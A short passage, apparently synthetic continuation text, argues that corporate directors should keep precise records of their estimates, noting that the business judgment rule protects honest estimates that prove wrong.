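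Directors should keep such precise records, even though company lawyers may resist because a plaintiff can quote an estimate that turned out badly. The business judgment rule protects honest estimates that prove wrong, and without a record the board can't tell which of its assumptions failed.
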